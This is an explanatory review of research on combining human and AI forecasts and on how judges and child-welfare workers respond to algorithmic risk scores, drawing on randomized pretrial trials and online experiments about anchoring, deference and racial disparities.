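*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), tested predictions of how much money 30 technology projects would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The best AI model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking, and the best of three trained investors reached 0.45. Combining the two gave 0.67, worse than the model alone.

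Equal weights don't explain that failure. If the combination was a simple average, the correlation between the model's ranking and the investor's works out to roughly 0.58, and even the ideal weights would have raised the 0.74 by less than 0.002. The investor and the model had the same project summaries, so the investor had little chance to add new information. A market price, by contrast, can reflect facts that thousands of traders have found for themselves.

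Adding a second AI model to the pool is also an alternative to adding a person. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among several models, and found that it was two from a specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT and Grok. In the Kickstarter study, adding a second strong model raised the correlation from 0.74 to 0.77, although the gain could be due to chance. An organisation that wants forecasts with different errors may find another model cheaper than a professional.

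### When a human forecast contains the AI's

To apply any of these weights correctly, we need to know which forecast came from whom. Suppose a person privately thinks an event has a 40% chance and an AI's forecast is 70%. An equal average gives 55%. If the person sees the AI's forecast first and moves a third of the way towards it, they submit 50%, and the average becomes 60%. The organiser meant to weight the two equally, but the AI's forecast now has two thirds of the weight.

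The problem is hard to notice because the person's forecast may have become more accurate. Someone who copies an excellent AI will have an excellent record but add nothing to a pool that already includes that AI.

This concern is realistic because de Neufville reports that top forecasters already use AI for research and analysis. How they use it matters. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) sorted people who forecast with a language model into those who adopted its answer with little thought, those who used it to check their own earlier guess, and those who worked back and forth with it. All entered forecasts under their own names. Only those who had already made a guess clearly had an independent number to record, and even they might change it before submitting.

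AI systems also get information from people. ForecastBench takes half of its questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, and it showed both the AI systems and the superforecasters a recent price for each of those questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' forecasts. The superforecasters could use the prices too, and one wrote that a market price of 36% was "about right", according to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*.

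Dominus, a pseudonymous writer, calculated how forecasters would have scored by submitting the market price. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. The superforecasters' median beat it by 0.017 Brier points and the leading AI system beat it by 0.022, but neither result is significant after accounting for the 527 tests. The superforecasters and the AI system may both have added something to the price, but both started from it, so the benchmark can't show how well either forecasts independently.

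Market prices also partly reflect AI forecasts. Alexander met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Trades like these move the price towards the AI's estimate, so averaging the price with a similar AI's forecast partly combines two similar AI forecasts.

Hiding human forecasts from AI systems is easier than stopping people from using chatbots. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots in its spring round, and Alur and colleagues blocked their system from the largest prediction-market websites. No similar safeguard keeps people from consulting a chatbot, so even a human forecast submitted first may not be independent.

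### What a machine does with a human forecast

Language models can also revise their forecasts after seeing human ones. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) first compared 12 models with a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions. The models' median forecast was statistically indistinguishable from the crowd's, according to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026). In a second study, two of the models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, made forecasts, received the human median and forecast again. Their accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but a plain average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than the revised forecasts. People who revise their forecasts after seeing advice show the same pattern.

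Basic models on ForecastBench also failed to make full use of the market prices they were given. Dominus reports their scores on an index where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying it.

Alur and colleagues' system did improve on the price, perhaps because it could search the news. A related test supports this explanation. A language model that combined ten AI forecasts of the same event was less accurate than their plain average (0.117 against 0.114), because it gave too much weight to outliers. When the model could also search for facts to settle disagreements, and the researchers kept only the changes it was highly confident about, the score improved to 0.1125. The model's revisions, like planners' adjustments, helped when they brought in new information.

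A forecast's label may also affect how much weight a machine gives it. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, had GPT-4 combine pairs of predictions. It gave predictions labelled human 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points less weight than unlabelled ones, while the label "machine learning" made no significant difference. They also report that GPT-4 penalised human errors more than machine errors, but their estimates don't clearly support this. Each extra unit of past error increased the penalty by 0.063 points for a human source and 0.075 for a machine. The bias against human forecasts is small, and an organisation can avoid it by averaging the forecasts with a fixed formula.

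### Will people still have something to add?

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for "Superforecasters plus AI". Its main argument is that machines learn from the past, so people will remain useful where data are sparse and conditions are changing. It adds that ForecastBench tested superforecasters working largely alone, while they normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts.

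As evidence, the company cites an interest-rate cut in September 2025. Superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and an AI system's fell below 90% before rising again. The superforecasters were right, but their Brier score was only 0.01 better than that of a 90% forecast, and a wrong 100% forecast gets the worst possible score.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the prediction market Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better. These scores assume that the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska, but the superforecasters would also lead if the Republican won. They rated Democrats' chances higher than the market did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all four, so one correct judgment about the national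 mood could explain much of the lead. The comparison also doesn't show whether people improve on the best AI, because it tests them only against a market.

Alexander expects AI systems to be well ahead of the best human forecasters by mid-2027 if the current trend continues. De Neufville thinks judgment matters less in forecasting than he once believed, because people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do. An AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He says it is still unclear how much human supervision AI forecasters need.

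Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict instead that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because human accuracy is already close to the limit set by chance. If both people and AI are near that limit, averaging their forecasts would help little, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. People would also have little to add if AI moved far ahead using the same public information. In both cases, a human forecast is most likely to improve the combined forecast when the person knows something the AI could not find.

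The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which will provide a comparison to replace the 2024 baseline. To measure what people add, the organisers would need participants to record their forecasts before seeing a market price or consulting an AI.

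## What do judges do with a risk score shown before they decide?

Judges mostly decide as they would have without the score. In randomized trials, showing judges a risk score reduced their disagreements with the tool's recommendation by only about a fifth in Wisconsin and about a tenth in Utah, and there is no clear sign that it changed how many people were later arrested. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the wider research in *Man and Machine* (2026) and concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

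These studies compare judges who have a score with judges who don't, or examine cases where a judge overrode the tool. None varied the point at which judges saw the score, so they can't show whether judges would use it better if they made their own assessment first.

### How nine facts become a recommendation

Both trials used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which relies on a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. Each fact adds a fixed number of points (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021, *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*).

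| Fact | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Pending charge at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier conviction | 1 | 1, or 2 for both a misdemeanor and a felony |
| Earlier violent conviction | none | 1, or 2 for three or more |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | none | 2 |
| Missed hearing in the past two years | 2, or 4 for two or more | 1, or 2 for two or more |
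| Missed hearing longer ago | 1 | none |
| Aged 22 or younger | none | 2 |

Fixed cut-offs turn each total into a score from 1 to 6. The violence flag works the same way but also counts whether the current charge is violent.

During the Wisconsin trial, Dane County used a table to turn scores into a recommendation. The table recommended cash bail, which a defendant has to deposit before going free, if either score was 5 or higher or if the defendant had the violence flag, an extradition or one of several serious violent charges. Otherwise it recommended a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. The county has since changed the table.

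Suppose a 30-year-old has a pending charge, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed hearing last year. The tool gives 4 points for the risk of missing court and 5 for the risk of a new arrest. Both totals convert to a score of 4, so the tool recommends a signature bond. A second missed hearing last year would raise the points for missing court to 6 and that score to 5. The tool would then recommend cash bail, even if the file held a hospital letter explaining the absence.

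The points come from data on past defendants, but recommending cash bail at a score of 5 is a policy choice about how much risk to accept. Another county could use the same scores and recommend release at that score.

The scores are also imperfect enough that a judge could know better in many cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found values between 0.64 and 0.73 for a measure of accuracy called the area under the curve. This is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who went on to miss court or be rearrested than to a randomly chosen defendant who didn't. Guessing would achieve 0.5.

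Dane County used an AI-first sequence, in which the judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them in time for the defendant's first hearing. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes one such hearing, for a man accused of assault who had also missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defence for a signature bond. The presiding official called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which favoured the signature bond. The score apparently settled the case. But the official recorded no answer before seeing the score, so we can't tell whether the case had already seemed close.

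### The Wisconsin trial

Dane County ran its trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai, Jiang and colleagues believe it was the first randomized test of a risk score's effect on real judicial decisions (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors didn't know which number was coming next, so they couldn't steer a case into either group.

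The published analyses cover 1,891 people arrested during the first year, followed for 12 months.

| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail, smaller amounts | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bail, above about $1,000 | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New arrest for violence | 5.2% | 6.3% |

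The two groups hardly differ, and chance could explain all the gaps. The trial could still have missed a modest effect, because the figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about 3.5 percentage points in the use of cash bail to a rise of about 4.3.

An average can also stay almost unchanged because shifts in opposite directions nearly cancel out. Ben-Michael and colleagues found this when they compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation, which staff calculated even when they withheld it from the judge. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the PSA and 52% after seeing it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing the PSA and 11% after seeing it.

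The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and in 24.5% after seeing it, so showing the score reduced disagreements by about a fifth.

That is a low rate of deference, somewhat lower than in the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. The comparison is loose because a bail decision involves more than a prediction, but it gives little support to the fear that judges follow any score they see without question.

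Two features of the trial may have made the effect look smaller. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* reports that a single judge heard all the cases. A judge who sees the PSA in half of their cases may learn how it works and apply the same reasoning to the other half. Even without the printout, the judge sometimes had parts of the same criminal history. The trial also can't show whether the scores, the recommendation or the history influenced the decisions, because the printout contained all three.

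These are also interim results, from about 40% of the trial's cases. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarised the trial's final report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Before those results were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that from January 2020 the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody. This ended the comparison with cases decided without it.

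### Did the score make the decisions better?

Agreeing with the score more often improves judges' decisions only if the score is right in the cases where they change their decision. To check this, researchers need to know how defendants who received cash bail would have behaved without it. The two teams that analysed the Wisconsin data approached this problem differently.

Imai and colleagues estimated how each defendant would have behaved under each possible decision. They concluded that, whatever the judge decided, 67% would have appeared in court and 20% would have missed a date. Bail could have changed the outcome for only the remaining 13%. If that is right, even a judge with a perfect prediction of who would miss court would often not know what to do about it.

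These estimates assume that the researchers' data included every fact that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. This is doubtful because the judge heard things in court that nobody recorded, so the researchers tested how much such information would change their results and found them largely stable. They saw hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards higher-risk men, but the data included only 400 women. They found no clear effect on racial differences.

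Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided that assumption by using the random assignment to estimate only the difference in errors between decisions made with and without the PSA. They counted unnecessary cash bail and releases that went wrong as errors. The PSA did not significantly change the error rate, whether they looked at missed hearings, new arrests or new arrests for violence.

The researchers' method gives only a range of results for the tool deciding by itself, but that range still shows that following every recommendation would have meant more unnecessary cash bail. Whether this makes the tool worse overall depends on how bad unnecessary cash bail is compared with a missed hearing or a new crime. For missed hearings, the judge alone was clearly better if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. The researchers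 tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool alone was clearly better.

This doesn't prove that the judge was better than the PSA at telling risky defendants from safe ones. The tool recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge, deciding without the tool, imposed it on about 25%. A stricter policy usually leads to more unnecessary bail, however good its predictions are. If the county had recommended cash bail only at higher scores, the same predictions might have compared much better with the judge's decisions.

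Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the facts the PSA uses to Llama 3, a language model far weaker than today's, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its choices would also have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's. A newer model might do better, but it would still lack whatever the judge learned from the police account and the hearing.

The researchers then looked for cases in which showing the score would help. The best simple rule was to show it only for defendants with fairly high scores and the violence flag. This rule would have reduced the error rate by just one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

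### The Utah trial

A larger trial in four Utah counties produced a clearer change in decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests. Judges made the first decision online, without a hearing. They read the charges and the arresting officer's account, and looked up as much criminal history as they wanted. They also saw the PSA if the defendant was in the group assigned to it.

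| | Wisconsin, without the PSA | Wisconsin, with the PSA | Utah, without the PSA | Utah, with the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

The Utah judges were much stricter than the PSA, which recommended release without cash bail in about two thirds of cases. Seeing the PSA raised the share of defendants they released from 20% to 28% when it recommended release without cash bail, but only from 15% to 16% when it didn't.

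The score removed about a tenth of the disagreements between judges and the tool in Utah, a smaller share than in Wisconsin, but it had a larger effect on how many people were released. In Wisconsin, the judge became stricter with some people and more lenient with others. In Utah, most disagreements were about people the tool would have released, so moving towards the tool mainly meant releasing more people. The effect of a score on the jail population therefore depends on how often judges defer to it, how strict they already are, and where the county sets its cut-offs.

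More lenient decisions did not clearly lead to more crime. Imai and colleagues give rearrest rates for each type of case. Combined, these come to about 16.3% of defendants rearrested within two years when the judge had no PSA and 17.1% when the judge had it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The Utah data also offer weak evidence that the judges noticed signs of risk that the tool missed, perhaps in the officer's account. Among defendants whom the tool would have recommended releasing, and whose judges didn't see the PSA, 14.0% of those given cash bail were later rearrested, compared with 9.8% of those whom the judge released. But defendants with the same recommendation can have different scores, and bail itself can affect behaviour, for instance if raising the money strains someone's finances.

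The judges decided from paper files without a hearing, and the researchers used this to deal with unseen outcomes. They obtained the files, including the officers' accounts, and used a language model to turn the text into data. They could then compare similar defendants who had received different decisions. This comparison is fair only if the researchers know everything relevant that the judge knew, which is much more plausible for a paper file than for a hearing.

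Imai and colleagues use this approach to argue that a risk score is too narrow because it estimates what will happen if a judge releases someone, but not whether bail would change that outcome. Bail might prevent a crime by one defendant and make no difference for another, even though both have a 30% risk of rearrest. They propose a "triage score" that would account for what would happen both with and without bail. They also found that whether the PSA improved decisions depends on how harmful one considers cash bail. The more harmful one considers it, the better the decisions made with the PSA look, because those decisions were more lenient.

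Reforms outside these trials are harder to interpret. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that courts in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more people after adopting the PSA together with other changes, with no rise in missed hearings or new charges. This is encouraging for the reforms as a whole, but it doesn't show what the score contributed.

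### When the prediction stays the same but the advice changes

A judge may follow a recommendation because it contains information, or because it protects the judge if something goes wrong. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) examines a test of these two explanations that Kentucky created by accident.

Kentucky's judges already received an algorithm's prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011 they also began to receive a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk, while the predictions stayed the same. The recommendation added no information about the defendant, so it should have made no difference if judges cared only about the information.

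Albright compared how decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a recommendation, with how they changed for high-risk defendants, who didn't. She attributed the difference between the two changes to the recommendation. Lenient decisions rose by 10 to 15 percentage points as a result, an increase of about 50%. She found a similar relative increase among defendants close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk, who differ little apart from the recommendation.

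She suggests that the recommendation shielded judges from some of the blame if someone they released committed a crime, because the legislature that designed it would share responsibility. The study's results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges might also have read the recommendation as a sign of what colleagues or lawmakers considered an acceptable risk.

Asking judges to write down an answer before they see the risk score may reduce anchoring on the score. They would still have an incentive to choose the option that is easiest to defend, but the record would show how often they moved toward that option after seeing the score.

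The effect also varied from judge to judge. Black defendants benefited less from the lenient recommendation than white defendants with the same risk score, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded to it less. A single statewide recommendation therefore widened the racial gap in lenient bail.

Albright avoided the problem of unseen outcomes by studying what judges decided, since court records include every decision. But we can't tell from her results whether the decisions improved.

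In 2018, Megan Stevenson studied the same reform by following decisions over time and found that its effects faded as judges returned to their old habits. A trial that ends after a year or two could therefore overstate a tool's long-term effect on decisions.

### Are judges right to override the score?

Judges in these studies often overrode the tool, so the value of showing them a score depends largely on whether their overrides are good. Simply counting what happened afterwards can't establish this, because the count leaves out people whom judges detained against the tool's advice.

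Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, worked around this gap by comparing judges who release more people with judges who release fewer. Suppose two judges each receive 100 similar defendants, because the court assigns cases more or less at random. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 miss court. The lenient judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. An analyst takes the lenient judge's 80, whose outcomes are all known, and has an algorithm pick the ten with the highest predicted risk. If seven of those ten missed court, detaining all ten would have left 70 people released, the same number as under the strict judge, but 8 would have missed court instead of 10.

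Kleinberg and colleagues built an algorithm for this purpose and compared its simulated releases with judges' real decisions. Albright lists the study among those in which an algorithm's choices outperformed unaided people's. The Wisconsin study made a different comparison, so its result need not contradict this one. In the example above, the algorithm and the strict judge release the same number of people, so they can differ only in how well they choose whom to release. In Wisconsin, the PSA's recommendations were also much stricter than the judge's decisions.

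Such a simulation can show that judges are misjudging risk, but not what would happen if a court gave them the algorithm's predictions. As the trials show, judges might ignore most of them. A judge may also have goals that the algorithm doesn't account for, such as sparing a defendant's family, so a decision that looks like a mistake about risk may be deliberate.

Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors in predicting defendants' behaviour, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Because this is a minimum, some of the other 80% may make such errors too.

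In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied overrides directly by comparing judges' decisions with what the algorithm would have done. They too used differences between judges to deal with unseen outcomes. Most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but a minority did better. Banning overrides would also prevent the good ones, so a court would do better to find out which judges' overrides help. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that there is still little evidence on when overrides improve decisions.

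Studies of overrides also miss part of what judges know. Suppose a judge would have disagreed with the tool in 30 of 100 cases but follows it in six of them after seeing the score. The record shows 24 overrides but not the six initial disagreements, in which the judge may have been right.

### Can professionals tell when a score is wrong?

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed what experienced staff do when a score is wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's contact with public services. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the fault fed the tool wrong values, often zeros, so workers sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers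 later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports.

The workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they had it, but they chose different ones. The share they investigated rose from 58% to 71% among cases the tool would place in its highest-risk category.

They also noticed many of the errors. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Reports that belonged in the highest-risk category were about equally likely to be investigated no matter how low the displayed score was.

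Workers were less successful at spotting scores that were too high. They needed a supervisor's approval to close a case that the tool had placed in its highest-risk category. They investigated 57% of the cases that the fault had put in that category, compared with 66% of all cases that appeared there. At lower displayed scores, they treated cases with exaggerated scores much like those with correct ones.

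The correct score is also a prediction, so matching it more closely doesn't prove that the workers were right, but what happened after investigations supports their decisions. Among investigated reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county later offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low, and to 15% of the others. These results exist only for reports that workers chose to investigate, so they don't cover children whom everyone missed.

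The workers had advantages that a judge with a risk score may lack. They could look up the records behind the score, where the correct information was still available. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. They had probably formed an impression from the call before they saw the score, since the score depended on who was involved in the report, but nobody recorded that impression. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who started after the tool arrived would catch as many errors.

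Judges have been less reliable at catching mistakes in official advice. Albright describes a 2012 study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, in which officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence and their errors changed the sentences judges imposed. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who cite a study of such errors in Maryland, add that judges were more likely to follow recommendations for violent offences that were too low, and tended to discount those that were too high. Judges evidently had some sense of when a recommendation was wrong, but acted on it more when the advice was too harsh.

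## Would risk scores be used better if people judged first?

People may use a risk score slightly better if they make their own prediction before seeing it, but the gain in accuracy is tiny and may not be due to the order. Two experiments, both with online participants rather than judges, have directly compared predicting first with seeing the score first. One found a small advantage for predicting first, and the other found no clear difference. Predicting first may bring people closer to following the score at the right rate, but there is no sign that it helps them notice when the score is wrong.

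### Six ways to use the same score

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 1,156 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small online jobs, to predict whether real defendants had missed court or been arrested before trial after their release. Each worker read short profiles of 40 defendants and estimated the chance for each in steps of ten percentage points. In a parallel experiment, 732 people predicted whether borrowers would default on loans. Participants in both experiments could earn a bonus for accuracy.

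The researchers built their own risk score from data on about 47,000 defendants, and it was about as accurate as the tools courts use. They then randomly assigned people to one of six conditions. The table shows average accuracy in four of them, measured as 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score shown with the profile | 0.774 | 0.802 |
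| Own prediction first, then the score and a chance to revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score shown with the profile, then the real outcome after each answer | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Of the other two conditions, one added an explanation to the score and the other had the score already filled in as the answer. Neither differed significantly from simply showing the score. Learning the real outcomes made people less accurate, apparently because they gave more answers of 0% or 100%.

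The human-first group did best in both experiments, but its lead over people who saw the risk score at once was only 0.008 for defendants. Dividing that lead by the spread of the scores for single predictions gives a Cohen's d of 0.03, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. Making the algorithm about 0.9% more accurate would have helped people just as much.

Green and Chen calculate that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. But they appear to treat one person's 40 predictions as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The similar result for loans is somewhat reassuring.

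About 32% of the 300 defendants in the experiment missed court or were arrested. Someone who answered 30% every time, without reading the profiles, would have scored about 0.781, almost the same as the human-first group and better than the people who saw the risk score at once. On loans, the human-first group did better than the 0.806 that someone would have scored by answering 30% every time.

### Did the order cause the improvement?

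The human-first group's first answers for defendants scored 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw a risk score, although both groups had the same information about the case. About two thirds of the human-first group's advantage over unaided people was therefore present before they saw the risk score for the defendant they were judging. For loans, the share was three quarters.

Green and Chen suggest that the scores for earlier cases had trained people to make better predictions. People's first answers about defendants improved over the 40 cases, and those about loans improved sharply after the first case. People may have learned which facts matter, or just how high the scores usually were. Answering 30% every time worked well, so knowing only the usual level could help a lot.

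People who saw the score right away could also have learned from earlier cases, but they never answered without a score, so we can't tell how much they learned. Judging first might improve learning because people can compare each score with their own answer. It also makes them consider each case twice. Either could be a good reason to ask for a first answer, but neither involves preventing anchoring.

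The human-first group may also have done better because its judgments ended up closer to the algorithm's. Accuracy was generally higher in the conditions where people matched the score more often. The algorithm was more accurate than the participants, so anything that brought people closer to it would tend to help, but moving closer to a worse algorithm could do harm.

The experiment may also understate the effect of judging first, because people who saw the score at once could still choose when to use it. One participant reported trying "not to look at it until I came to my own conclusion", while others started from the score and adjusted it. The experiment therefore compared requiring a first answer with letting people choose their own approach, as a judge can when the score comes with the file.

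### Racial disparities in the use of the score

Green and Chen also used the weight-of-advice formula to measure whether a score influenced people equally when they assessed Black and white defendants. Among people who saw the score at once, scores that pointed to a higher risk had a weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. That difference of 0.38 compares with a difference of 0.07 in the human-first group.

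Much of that improvement could come from how Green and Chen measured influence. For the human-first group, the formula used each person's own first answer. People who saw the score at once hadn't given one, so the researchers substituted the average answer of people who never saw a score.

Suppose people who see no scores put a defendant's risk at 30% on average, and the defendant's score is 50%. A participant has learned from similar defendants' scores to answer 40%, and ignores this defendant's score. If the participant saw the score at once, the formula gives the score a weight of (40 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.5. If the participant wrote down 40% before seeing the score and kept that answer, the weight is 0. If people learn different things from earlier scores for Black and white defendants, the human-first figures will leave out a disparity that the other figures include.

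Green and Chen's other measure is better evidence that judging first reduced the disparity, because it avoids this problem by comparing final answers directly with the score. When people saw the score immediately, their answers were 2.3 percentage points higher, relative to the score, for Black defendants than for white defendants. In the human-first group, the difference was 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

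Noti and Chen (2023), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, repeated the human-first condition with the same defendants and algorithm. People again gave more weight to scores that pointed to a higher risk when the defendant was Black (0.35) than when the defendant was white (0.27). But their final answers, relative to the score, were no longer higher for Black defendants. No group saw the score from the start, so the experiment can't confirm that having people judge first reduces disparities.

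Using a score the same way for Black and white defendants also doesn't make error rates equal. Noti and Chen counted any prediction above 30% as high risk. Among defendants who later appeared in court and stayed out of trouble, the human-first group had rated 46% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants as high risk. A measure that combines this gap with the gap in missed risks was 0.152 for the human-first group and 0.094 for people who never saw a score. The algorithm's gap was larger than either, so following it more closely could widen the gap in people's errors.

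These gaps reflect more than prejudice. In Green and Chen's sample, 40% of Black defendants and 21% of white defendants missed court or were arrested. Applying one cut-off to groups with different rates usually produces different error rates. A court that wants to reduce such gaps would have to examine the score and the cut-off as well as when judges see the score.

### Following the score at the right rate, or in the right cases

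Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) also compared the two orders, in an experiment that *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* describes and reanalyses. Online participants read a defendant's demographic details, current charge and criminal history, then estimated the chance of rearrest and predicted yes or no whether it would happen. One group saw the AI's prediction together with the question, while the other made a prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's.

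Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy, in either kind of error, or in how well people ranked defendants by risk. But people can reach the same accuracy by making different mistakes, and the reanalysis separates two kinds. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss (the term is unrelated to race) comes from following it in the wrong cases.

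Suppose a person and an AI disagree about 100 defendants, and exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right about 40 of the 50 defendants with long criminal records. The other 50 have something unusual in their files, and the AI is right about only 15 of them, so the person is right about the remaining 35. If the person follows the AI only for the long records, they will be right 40 + 35 = 75 times. Always following the AI gives 55 right answers, so choosing when to follow it can add as many as 20.

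The table compares two people who don't choose perfectly. One follows the AI for 20 of the long records and 10 of the unusual files, and the other follows it for 25 of the long records and 15 of the unusual files.

| | Follows the AI 30 times | Follows the AI 40 times |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible result | 75 | 75 |
| Best possible result when following the AI this often | 63 | 69 |
| Actual result | 53 | 54 |
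| Reliance loss | (75 − 63) / 20 = 0.6 | (75 − 69) / 20 = 0.3 |
| Discrimination loss | (63 − 53) / 20 = 0.5 | (69 − 54) / 20 = 0.75 |

The person who follows the AI 40 times is closer to the ideal rate of 50 but gets only one more answer right, because half of the ten extra times they follow the AI are in cases where it is usually wrong.

The reanalysis found a similar pattern in the real data. People who judged first had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's answer at once, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. This held for both their probabilities and their yes-or-no answers. Judging first seems to have brought people closer to the right overall rate of following the AI, without helping them recognise when they should follow it.

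The result is less certain than the original finding of no clear difference. Both losses depend on each person's unaided answer, but people who saw the AI's answer from the start had not given one for that case, so their figures depend on what the analysis used instead. The method also treats every final answer as a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, although someone who gives a probability can choose any value in between. It estimates the best possible result partly with hindsight, but the researchers reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

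How often people follow an AI may also matter less than when they follow it. The same paper reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. They followed the AI more often than they should have, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that is typical, a change that affects only how often people follow the AI won't help much.

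Two other remedies seem more promising. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, telling people how accurate the AI was reduced discrimination loss more than highlighting the words its prediction was based on. When Berger and colleagues compared methods for predicting rearrest, letting a second person settle disagreements between the first person and the AI gave more accurate answers than letting the first person revise.

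### How strongly does a score pull people?

Researchers can measure how much a risk score influences people by changing the score. In one test, online workers rated the risk of 40 defendants from Broward County, Florida, with the help of scores from a commercial tool called COMPAS. The researchers lowered the scores by three points for one group of workers and raised them by three for the other, keeping them between 0 and 10. The average rating was 3.88 with the lowered scores and 5.96 with the raised ones, a gap about 57% as large as the gap between the scores.

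The workers had no reason to suspect the scores, so following them made some sense, although this is often described as anchoring. The result does show that people couldn't reliably correct a large error in the score using the facts in a short profile. In a companion experiment with unaltered scores, people were right 51.0% of the time with a score and 54.2% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time. Neither experiment asked people to judge before seeing a score, so they can't show whether doing so would reduce the score's influence.

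In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 online participants whether each of 50 Broward County defendants would commit a crime within two years. Participants always answered first, then saw a computer program's prediction, read that such predictions were right 68% of the time, and answered again.

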